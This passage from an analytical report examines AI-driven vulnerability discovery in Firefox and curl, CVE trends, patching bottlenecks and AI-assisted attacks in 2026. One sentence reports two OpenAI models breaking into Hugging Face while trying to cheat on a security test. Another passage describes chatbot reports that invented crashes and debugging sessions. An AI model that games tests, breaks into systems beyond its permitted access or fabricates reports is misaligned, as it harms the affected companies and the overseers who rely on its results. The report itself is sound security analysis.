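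Sampling works less well for judging importance, because experts disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think scientists would soon learn to game any single measure of progress, as they already game paper and citation counts. They see some hope, because universities may have to stop counting papers once papers are easy to produce. Contaldi thinks publication counts from after late 2025 can no longer be compared with earlier ones in the affected fields. The alternative is to wait and see which results other people use, but most of 2026's extra mathematics papers are only a few months old.

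## How many software flaws agents find, and whether the supply runs out

Reported software flaws are judged sooner than papers. A program's maintainers look at the evidence and either change the code or reject the report, often within hours or days. The Firefox and curl projects have published unusually detailed records of this work. Curl is a data-transfer program that runs inside phones, cars and televisions. Both programs had been through years of fuzzing and expert review before agents found hundreds of serious flaws in Firefox and a long series of minor ones in curl.

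### The Firefox record

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. Its engineers had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to review risky code, but the models raised too many false alarms. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla more than a dozen flaws they had found with Claude Opus 4.6, each with a short test that reproduced it. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the collaboration eventually found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Anthropic counted these as 112 correct reports. Mozilla fixed the 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148.

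The company then searched Firefox with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found 271 more vulnerabilities, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. It fixed them in Firefox 150, released on 21 April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, which normally means a malicious website could exploit them, according to Techzine's *Mozilla*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes two of these flaws, which had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years. A web page could trigger a third just by containing a table with more than 65,535 rows, because Firefox stored a number in a space too small to hold it. Years of fuzzing had missed this third flaw.

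Mozilla's monthly total of fixes rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, and to 423 in April. The 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview were nearly two-thirds of the April total. The rest came from other AI searches, Mozilla's other methods and outside reports, which had also increased. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search began in one component of the browser, and Mozilla had since built a better system for directing the models. Its engineers were already using that system with Opus 4.6 to find many new flaws before they switched to Mythos Preview.

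### Turning a suspicion into a fix

Mozilla built the system on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. The system runs many temporary virtual machines at once, and on each one a model searches a particular file, much as in Carlini's script. When the model finds a possible flaw, it writes a test to trigger it and runs the test on a build of Firefox that crashes on memory errors. Mozilla treats such a crash as strong evidence of a real flaw. A second model reviews the finding before any engineer sees it. The system also has to recognise flaws that Mozilla already knows about. Engineers then triage the new ones and write and ship patches.

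Sandbox escapes need a different test because they matter only once an attacker controls the part of Firefox that displays web pages. Mozilla simulates this by letting the model rewrite the code in that part, but not the code outside the sandbox. This is a reasonable way to test the sandbox by itself. To use a confirmed escape, though, an attacker would first need another flaw to take control of that part of Firefox.

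Researchers had once escaped the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing those templates by default instead of fixing the escapes one by one. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times and failed, because that single design change had also closed off flaws that nobody had yet found.

### Firefox after April

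Mozilla's security advisories, the public lists of what each release fixes, don't give a consistent count of flaws over time because Mozilla changed how it counts. It used to group the memory errors that its own staff found under a single CVE, as in the advisory for Firefox 150.0.1 (Mozilla, 2026). Now each error gets its own entry, according to a note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), so the same number of errors produces a higher total.

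| Period or release | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical month of 2025 | 20–30 | Security bugs fixed |
| Release of 11 November 2025 | 16 | Entries in an outside bulletin |
| Firefox 148, early 2026 | 22 | Vulnerabilities from the Opus 4.6 search |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | Security bugs fixed |
| Firefox 150, 21 April 2026 | 271 | Vulnerabilities from the Mythos Preview search |
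| April 2026 | 423 | Security bugs fixed |
| Release of 16 June 2026 | 42 | Entries in an outside bulletin |
| Firefox 161, 24 November 2026 | 110 | Vulnerabilities fixed, under the new counting |

The bulletins are *SB2025111145* (2025) and *SB2026061653* (2026) from Cybersecurity Help, a company that lists known vulnerabilities. The November 2026 figure comes from International Business Times' *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules* (2026). The number of reported fixes more than doubled between the June and November releases, but some or all of that increase could come from the new counting.

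Since September, Mozilla has also been moving from a new version every four weeks to one every two, so each release covers less time. If Firefox 161 was typical, Mozilla was fixing about 240 vulnerabilities a month in November, a little over half the April figure and roughly ten times the 2025 rate. But this estimate rests on one release, and an entry in an advisory may not match a fix in Mozilla's monthly totals. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

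The advisories also show little about how people found the flaws. Of the first 20 entries for Firefox 158, nine credit Mozilla and six credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI, but none names a tool. An entry in the April advisory does, crediting Carlini and colleagues "using Claude".

### Scanning curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads it. In the months before he saw any results from Mythos Preview, he and his colleagues scanned the code with several AI tools, including one from Fort's company, AISLE. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that the scans led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and that probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities.

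On 6 May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he thinks modern AI tools in general find flaws far better than older code analysers did. He attributes the small number of vulnerabilities to earlier tools having already found the easier bugs.

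But the supply of flaws had not run out. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and expected to publish about 30 CVEs in the first half of the year. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in curl's whole history up to May. About 50 of the 81 must therefore have been found after the Mythos Preview scan, which had found one. Some may have been in newer code, but a single scan by a strong model was evidently a poor guide to how many flaws remained.

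In November Anthropic scanned curl again through its free service for open-source projects and reported 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bugs at all. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

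Only 11% of the 45 reports were vulnerabilities, but 41 pointed to something that needed fixing. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have counted more of the reports as vulnerabilities in the spring. Firefox's system could settle many cases by checking whether the browser crashed. That would help less with curl, where only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language (one that prevents most memory errors) would probably have avoided. For many of the others, somebody has to decide what the program should have done.

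Stenberg (2026) noted in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, that new findings tend to be less serious. He expected the number of reports to keep rising before the wave eventually slowed.

### A hundred thousand CVEs

In February 2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast about 44,000 CVEs for the year (Gamblin, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). By June it had raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The actual count passed 66,000 in September. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) total about 106,000 from January to November, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025. If December matches November, the 2026 total will be about 123,000.

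Much of the increase early in the year had little to do with new discoveries. Gamblin traced nearly all of the excess up to April to two organisations that had greatly expanded their publishing. Help Net Security reports that GitHub and the security company VulnCheck added old flaws that were missing from the catalogue. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* reports that the growth in monthly CVEs sped up in October 2022, before AI could have caused it.

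Those explanations account less well for the summer's increase. Epoch AI (2026) counted only flaws of high or critical severity published by 21 large companies and open-source projects. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cautions that more people were looking for flaws, as well as using better tools. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in July, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier. A Chrome update that month fixed 433, up from 11. Google had found 401 of the Chrome flaws itself, and the browser's director of engineering attributed the increase to better AI models and more investment.

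The extra CVEs are not mostly trivial, at least by their official severity scores. In Epoch AI's figures, 48% of January's entries and 46% of November's were of high or critical severity. Growth slowed in the autumn, from 26% in August to 14% in October and 1% in November. The supply of flaws may be shrinking, or the people who check and publish entries may have been working at full capacity. Help Net Security notes that a dip in the count often means only that people were ill or on holiday.

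### The flaws credited to AI

Researchers at Berkeley count the CVEs that credit AI agents with the discovery. By mid-2026 they had found 361, about 2% of new CVEs, according to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. An analyst at the security company Zenity thinks this is almost certainly an underestimate, because flaws are published some time after they are discovered and many entries don't mention the tools used. The Firefox 158 advisory is an example of how easily such undercounting happens.

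The gap between findings and CVEs is larger in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published CVEs when VulnCheck examined the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. If a tenth of the 23,000 were real and eventually published, they would be six times the Berkeley total.

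VulnCheck combined the Berkeley data with its own records from Project Glasswing and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the period. Only one of the 14 came from Project Glasswing. Another was a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program for passing messages between systems. VulnCheck says a researcher found it with Claude's help.

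This is reassuring about flaws that defenders find and publish, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers, who don't credit their tools and have no reason to report what they find. The Berkeley data also suggest that agents find a different mix of flaws, with many memory errors, which often receive high severity scores, and fewer of the classic website flaws. According to Elektroniktidningen, the memory errors agents find are less likely to be used in attacks, and the severity scores hardly help predict which ones will be.

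### Are the defects finite?

Mozilla ended its April announcement by claiming that "the defects are finite" and that it would soon be possible to find them all. One reason it gave was that Mythos Preview had matched expert human researchers without surpassing them. The other was that Mozilla's engineers build Firefox from separate modules so that people can reason about each one, and they doubt that future models will uncover entirely new forms of flaw in such code. If they are right, a search that matches the best human researchers will eventually find all the flaws.

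Programmers go on writing new code, though, and some of it contains new flaws. Let S be the number of undiscovered flaws in a program. Suppose programmers add b flaws a month, and searchers find and fix a share r of the stock each month. The stock then changes at the rate

dS/dt = b − rS

and searchers find rS flaws a month. The stock stops changing when rS equals b, that is, when people find flaws as fast as programmers create them.

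In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 undiscovered flaws, 20 new ones are added each month (b = 20), and searchers find 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month (r = 0.02). They therefore find 20 a month, and the stock stays level. If agents raise r to 0.2, the number found jumps to 200 a month. After t months it is 20 + 180e^(−0.2t), which falls to about 86 after five months. The table compares this case with one where a stronger model doubles r to 0.4 after six months, and one where AI-written code triples b from the start.

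| Months after the jump | r = 0.2 | r doubles to 0.4 at month 6 | r = 0.2 and b triples to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 86 | 86 | 112 |
| 6 | 74 | 148 | 102 |
| 12 | 36 | 32 | 73 |
| 24 | 21 | 20 | 61 |
| Long run | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Flaws left in the long run | 100 | 50 | 300 |

In the long run, the number of flaws found each month depends only on b. Better searching raises this number only temporarily, but the gain in safety lasts, because the program ends up with a tenth as many flaws and the average new flaw survives for five months instead of fifty. A stronger model brings another burst of finds, but each doubling of r halves the long-run stock of flaws, so later bursts have less to draw on. If new models arrive every few months, the bursts could overlap and look like a lasting rise for some time.

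AI-written code is the greater threat to Mozilla's hopes. If b rose tenfold along with r, searchers would find 200 flaws a month indefinitely, and the stock would stay at 1,000. Repair work would increase tenfold without making the program any safer. Agents can produce code very cheaply. Stenberg describes a project that converted curl's 185,000 lines into 340,000 lines of another language in a few weeks, for a claimed $8,600. Mozilla warns in its announcement that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, which would undermine Mozilla's argument.

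Agents can also lower b by catching flaws before release. Curl's maintainers use AI tools to review proposed changes, and Mozilla is looking into checking each new patch automatically. Whether b rises or falls will depend on how much more code people produce and how much of it they check this way. Some new flaws may go unrecorded, because people now use AI to generate small throwaway applications whose flaws get no CVE.

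### Reading the records against the model

The jump in Firefox's fixes fits the model, but the peak alone doesn't show how many flaws remain. If roughly as many flaws are fixed each month as are found, the 423 fixed in April could be a tenth of about 4,200 flaws or two-fifths of about 1,060. The excess over the old rate would take about seven months to halve if a tenth of the remaining flaws were found each month, and less than two months if two-fifths were. The rough figure of 240 fixes a month in November fits the slower decline, which would leave a couple of thousand flaws to find. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because it depends on a single release and two ways of counting, and new models arrived in the meantime.

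A drop in the number of flaws found each month wouldn't prove that few remained, either. Suppose agents can recognise only half of the 1,000 flaws in the example and find 38% of those each month, while people continue to find 2% of the rest. The total found starts at 200 a month, as before, but falls to 47 within five months, and more than 500 flaws remain indefinitely. The best check is to have someone else search with different tools. This happened with curl, though nobody planned it as a check. After Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability, many people scanning with other tools found about 50.

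CVE totals can rise even if the supply of flaws is finite, because programs get their first thorough search at different times. If agents began searching one more program with the numbers above every month, the combined extra finds would climb from 180 a month towards nearly 1,000, even as each program's own finds declined. The monthly total would start to fall only when few unsearched programs remained.

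Stenberg's experience raises a harder problem for the claim. He says that curl's options and protocols can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and that AI tools will keep trying them all and calling every small surprise a vulnerability. Real users would never choose many of these combinations. Mozilla is counting mistakes in the code, and a program can contain only so many of those, but much of the work at curl is deciding whether odd behaviour is a mistake at all. Curl may have almost no serious flaws left to find and still keep receiving reports. All the vulnerabilities found in curl in the few years before May 2026 were of low or medium severity, and the project last published a high-severity one in October 2023.

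### How Ptacek's forecast fared

In March, Ptacek predicted that agents would soon do much of the work. By autumn this had come true at curl, where Stenberg says AI played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. At Mozilla, a single model accounted for nearly two-thirds of April's fixes. The Berkeley figure of 2% is weak evidence against this, because advisories seldom name a tool.

He also expected a sudden change. Firefox's monthly fixes rose about sixfold between March and April, but the worldwide count of CVEs tripled more slowly, from April to November. Each software maker had to begin its own search, and someone had to publish the results.

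His description of the method was partly right. Mozilla's agents each start from one file with a fairly simple task, but Mozilla found that it needed the whole system around them to make the results useful, and had to fit that system to Firefox's code and procedures. Ptacek's friend who favoured specialised tools was right about the work of confirming and handling flaws.

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek also asked whether open-source projects could cope with a steady feed of verified, high-severity flaws. The reports to curl have become real and reproducible, and Stenberg says the invented ones practically disappeared in the spring. Hardly any of the flaws reported to curl were serious, though, while most of the 271 found in Firefox were. Curl's maintainers had spent decades hardening a much smaller program, so other projects may well look more like Firefox. Ptacek also predicted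 an interesting year for Chrome, iOS and Android. That held up for Chrome, which had 433 fixes in one update, and for Apple, which addressed 187 vulnerabilities across its systems in July, according to SANS (2026).

The forecast of exploits that combine several flaws also came true quickly. In July, OpenAI reported that two of its models, working together, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. According to Epoch AI, they combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems.

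By the middle of the year there was less sign that attackers had begun to target all kinds of software. The Next Web reports that known exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while published CVEs rose 45%. A third of the exploited flaws were in systems for publishing websites, which was already the most targeted category. These figures end before the largest rise in discoveries. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google had counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 by the end of August, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

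Ptacek's claim that closed source code would offer little protection is harder to judge. Microsoft and Oracle, which keep much of their code private, both fixed record numbers of flaws in July. But their own staff can read that code, so those totals don't show how well an outsider's agent would find flaws without it.

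## Whether repairs keep up with discovery, and whom the speed favours

A software flaw stays dangerous until the affected machines are running a repaired version. Agents have sped up finding and reporting flaws much more than repairing them and installing the updates. The curl project's records are detailed enough to show where the remaining time goes.

### From report to installation

Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team first answers each report to show the sender that a person has seen it. The team then checks the claim and either accepts it or explains why not. *The pressure* lists the work that follows when a report is accepted (Stenberg, 2026). Someone must judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the finder.

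A report takes hours or days to handle, according to Stenberg's October slides, and once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. The patch goes into curl's public code as soon as it works, but the CVE and the advisory wait for the next release, as Stenberg explains elsewhere. Companies that build curl into phones, cars and televisions then have to add the new version to their products, and owners have to install the update. Stenberg estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion installations.

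Large organisations add a further delay by testing updates before installing them, because a bad update can break the system it was meant to protect, as the security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*.

Agents can help with checking, patching and drafting, but people still decide whether odd behaviour is a vulnerability, take responsibility for the patch, set the release date and agree to the update.

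### The load on maintainers

Until early 2026, curl's problem was worthless reports written by chatbots. In his slides, Stenberg analyses one that described a flaw in a function that did not exist, a crash that never happened, and a debugging session the chatbot had made up. Curl paid bounties for real vulnerabilities, which encouraged people to submit even wild guesses, so the project ended the payments on 1 February.

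By spring the worthless reports had stopped and good ones were arriving instead. By May there was more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Ending the bounty removed one motive for sending bad reports, but Stenberg mainly credits better tools. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, which are also widely used open-source projects, backed up his account, according to Elektroniktidningen.

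Most of the good reports still don't describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that about 43% of this year's reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, and that the 11% confirmation rate for Anthropic's November scan was below the year's average. That average is probably between 11% and about 30%. Stenberg (2026) had counted 81 vulnerabilities by November, which is at most about 30% of reports if at least one arrived each day apart from a break in July. An expert with good tools can do worse. Stenberg (2026) told readers of his weekly letter that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in June, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues, of which the team treated one as a vulnerability.

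Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl. If a report takes him four hours, one report a day takes up 28 of those hours. In early June, Stenberg (2026) apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. The project took no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers who paid for support were exempt, according to The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday*.

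Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break had gone fine and was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But honest finders had to hold back their discoveries for a month, and nobody knows whether an attacker made the same ones. In October curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, a few weeks earlier than planned, because one was rather significant, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Curl has kept up so far, but its other work has suffered.

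Other projects report the same pressure. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, has a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities, which researchers now use at record scale, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026).

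When reports arrive faster than a team can handle them, the backlog grows every month. If 70 reports arrive each month and the team can handle 30, 480 are waiting after a year, and a new report will wait sixteen months. If a filter removes half of the reports before anyone reads them, only 60 are waiting after a year, and the wait is two months. The capacity of 30 is invented, but the example shows why maintainers care so much about duplicates and padding.

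In May, Linus Torvalds wrote that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. He asked them to send a patch as well as a report. The same month GitHub, which pays people who report flaws in its service, began requiring a working demonstration with each report. Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, said some companies had shut down their reward programmes entirely, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

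The flood may also drive away the researchers whose reports are most worth reading. Shubham Shah, a respected researcher quoted in the same article, says that companies now take far longer to act on genuine findings and can't tell him from someone with no record. He no longer expects to send original research to some programmes he has contributed to for a decade. If the best researchers do know techniques that agents won't rediscover, their departure would be a real loss.

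### Sorting thousands of findings

In his slides, Stenberg quotes cost figures from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. A security engineer spending half an hour on each finding would need 1,780 hours to review them all, which is most of a working year. The company priced this review at $128,000, not including any fixes. That is about $36 per finding, compared with about nine cents per finding for the scan.

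Half an hour is not an inflated figure, though a vendor has reason to make raw scanning look like a poor choice. A maintainer of ImageMagick, the image program, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report. The assumption that a person would look at all 3,560 is weaker, because in practice a team would first merge duplicates and have a program test the rest, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

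Microsoft has built a system to do that on a larger scale. MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some search for flaws, and others argue for and against each finding, merge duplicates and, where they can, prove that the flaw can be exploited, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*. In a test on private software with 21 planted flaws, it found them all and raised no false alarms. It also found 16 flaws in Windows, which Microsoft has patched. Maintainers would also want to know how many wrong findings MDASH produced on real code, but Microsoft did not publish that figure, as iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out.

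GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, then tried the approach on six open-source projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. They turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Microsoft's model did the scanning, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in a released version, 商傳媒 reported in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

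The pilot greatly reduced how much maintainers had to read, and more than half of the reports led to a repair, which suggests that the checking was good. But it needed experts paid for by Microsoft, and GitHub was already funding security at all six projects. Microsoft also used the occasion to launch its next security model. It would be hard to give two days of experts' time to each of the many thousands of smaller projects. Even with that help, the six projects still had 85 of the 99 flaws in their latest released versions in mid-November. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

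Agents could save some of that time by writing patches, but maintainers reject those that fix only part of the problem, take the wrong approach or break something that worked. In April Schneier doubted that AI would be as good at patching vulnerabilities as at finding them, because patching takes broader testing and a better understanding of the whole program. Curl's experience partly supports him. AI tools can now produce patches and test cases, but Stenberg says that the reports he receives rarely contain a fix, and Anthropic's November scan proposed one harmful fix. An agent that writes good patches would help Netty more than curl, where deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability takes longer than writing the patch.

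### Coalitions and a clearing house

Infosecurity Magazine describes several larger efforts that companies and the US government announced between May and July. IBM and its software subsidiary Red Hat say they have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Project Lightwell. A bank that finds a flaw in an open-source package reports it to Red Hat, which judges its severity and writes a fix for the exact version the bank runs. Companies often stay on an old version for years because a new one might break their systems, so they can install a fix for the old version sooner than they could upgrade.

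Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, began when two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, found more flaws in open-source packages than they could fix. Members pool their findings, Chainguard repairs the packages privately, and members receive the repaired versions before the flaws are announced. Chainguard's chief executive said in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, which may not mean it had repaired them. A pool of that size would be valuable to an attacker who stole it. Early access also favours members, because everyone else has to wait for the public fix.

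The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, is setting up Akrites, a shared response team for maintainers with one standard procedure for reporting flaws privately. Two other alliances, one for financial companies and one led by the chipmaker Nvidia, have similar aims. The government's programme, Gold Eagle, is meant to become a national clearing house that receives reports of flaws and speeds up repairs.

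Several of these schemes address the right problem, the shortage of people who can judge and fix flaws. They could also let maintainers deal with several coalitions instead of hundreds of strangers, but that would be an improvement only if the coalitions send finished work. The useful measure is how many repairs they have delivered to the public versions of programs, which the 40,000 figure doesn't show.

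### Why cheap discovery could favour defenders

Mozilla ended its account of the 271 Firefox flaws by claiming that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Anyone can search for flaws, but a defender who finds one can remove it for good, taking it away from every attacker who relied on it at once. A defender can also search new code before releasing it, when no attacker has had a chance to look. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) agrees with Mozilla, provided defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly.

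Firefox meets the condition about as well as any program can, because Mozilla has paid staff, controls the whole program and can send updates straight to its users. Devices such as cameras, cars and factory controllers are at the other extreme, and some of them can't be updated at all. In August US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated programs and known flaws against Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Discovering the flaws had not protected those controllers. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software of this kind if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them.

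Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update. If attackers need 45 days to work out the flaw from the fix, the company is safe. If agents cut that to two days, the company is exposed for 28 days, and installing twice as fast would still leave it exposed for 13. Open-source projects have an additional gap, because the fix is public before the release. Stenberg (2026) says this gap can be several weeks at curl.

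These gaps weaken the custom of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can work backwards from public clues to a usable flaw, so secrecy protects less and patches have to come faster. Elektroniktidningen reports that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, calls secrecy pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish them the next day. The duplicate reports that annoy Torvalds support Tarreau's view, because if several honest people find the same flaw in a week, a dishonest person could find it too.

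Since 26 October, curl has asked people who find flaws of low or medium severity to report them in public, and it handles only the serious ones privately. This leaves the team with less to keep secret and lets anyone spot a duplicate report. The same policy would be a bad choice for a project whose flaws are mostly dangerous.

Faster patching also has risks. In November, outages hit Microsoft's services, banks and US air traffic control. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that organisations caused them by rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that officials attributed most of the outages affecting Microsoft and US agencies to technical faults rather than attacks. This is consistent with TechRadar's explanation but does not confirm it.

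Defenders can share the cost of searching for flaws, as Athena's members do. Attackers can already spread that cost over many targets, because one flaw in a popular program works against everyone who runs it. Schneier writes that nobody yet knows, among other things, how many subtle flaws will remain after the obvious ones are gone. He is optimistic mainly about new software.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

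On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers had combined tools that companies use to test their own defences with cheap open models. Some services went down and some systems were breached, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

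The attackers used old weaknesses such as guessable passwords, which organisations had let accumulate for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They did not use newly discovered flaws, or even known flaws that the victims had failed to patch. AI had made these simple attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Better discovery did not cause them, and none of the repairs at Firefox or curl could have stopped them.

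Ptacek's argument about scarce attention explains the rise better than the race over patches does. Many badly run companies were safe only because no attacker had bothered with them, but agents do attack them. Defenders have no special advantage here, because many thousands of separate organisations must each do dull work they had already put off to close the gaps.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. It had received 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com.

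One attack on a cloud company can lead to reports from many of its customers, which may account for part of that jump. The count also depends on when companies notice a breach, since they must report within three to five days of discovering it. It leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, which lowers the total. The commission's figures do not show how many of the attacks used AI, although Nippon.com thinks many did. Even if half of the October reports were repeats of a single attack, the rate would be more than double September's.

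Reuters asked 16 companies that respond to breaches or insure against them about October. Many put the increase at between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

| Company | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | About three times as many | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many | Average for 2026 |
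| Kroll | 72% more | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

Most of these companies sell help after a breach and so gain from alarm, but two of them reported no increase at all. Rapid7 added that its severe incidents had stayed level while lesser intrusions rose. If that holds more widely, agents have so far increased minor break-ins more than severe ones. Severe attacks still happened, including the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October.

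Sygnia's chief executive described an American company that tried to pay a ransom. The gang replied that it was too busy and would come back when it had capacity. Criminals evidently have bottlenecks too, but this one won't protect anyone for long if they automate it.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The campaigns needed only limited human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. Neither warning gives enough information to calculate a rate, so they confirm that the attacks are happening but give little indication of how much they have grown.

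Researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. The case is awkward for both sides of the argument, because defenders found the flaws first, as Mozilla hoped, but European governments still had to take sites offline on 21 October for repairs. The NCSC still expects AI to be used more for scaling up known methods than for finding new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

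### What would count as progress in security

The number of flaws fixed measures how much repair work gets done. If software were also becoming safer, new searches would turn up only minor flaws, flaws would survive for less time before someone removed them, and there would be fewer serious break-ins.

Apart from an exception in October, curl's flaws have become increasingly minor, which is some evidence of the first. The second is harder to measure, because the timing should end only when users have installed the fix. Curl's developers can't tell which of its thirty billion copies are up to date, and the GitHub pilot could count releases but not installations.

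Official counts of serious break-ins should be the best measure, but the British ones are hard to interpret. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 2026), down from 204 the year before (HSToday, *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, 2025). But during 2026 the agency's head said that it was still handling about four such incidents a week, the same rate as the year before (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). That rate would give about 208 a year, so the agency may have changed how it counts. Both annual totals also end before the autumn.

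No measure yet shows that agents have made computer users safer overall. That is weak evidence against Mozilla's claim, since most of the autumn's attacks did not exploit software flaws. Counting breaches by cause would help test the claim. If break-ins through software flaws fell while break-ins through weak passwords rose, Mozilla could be right about software even as organisations became less safe.

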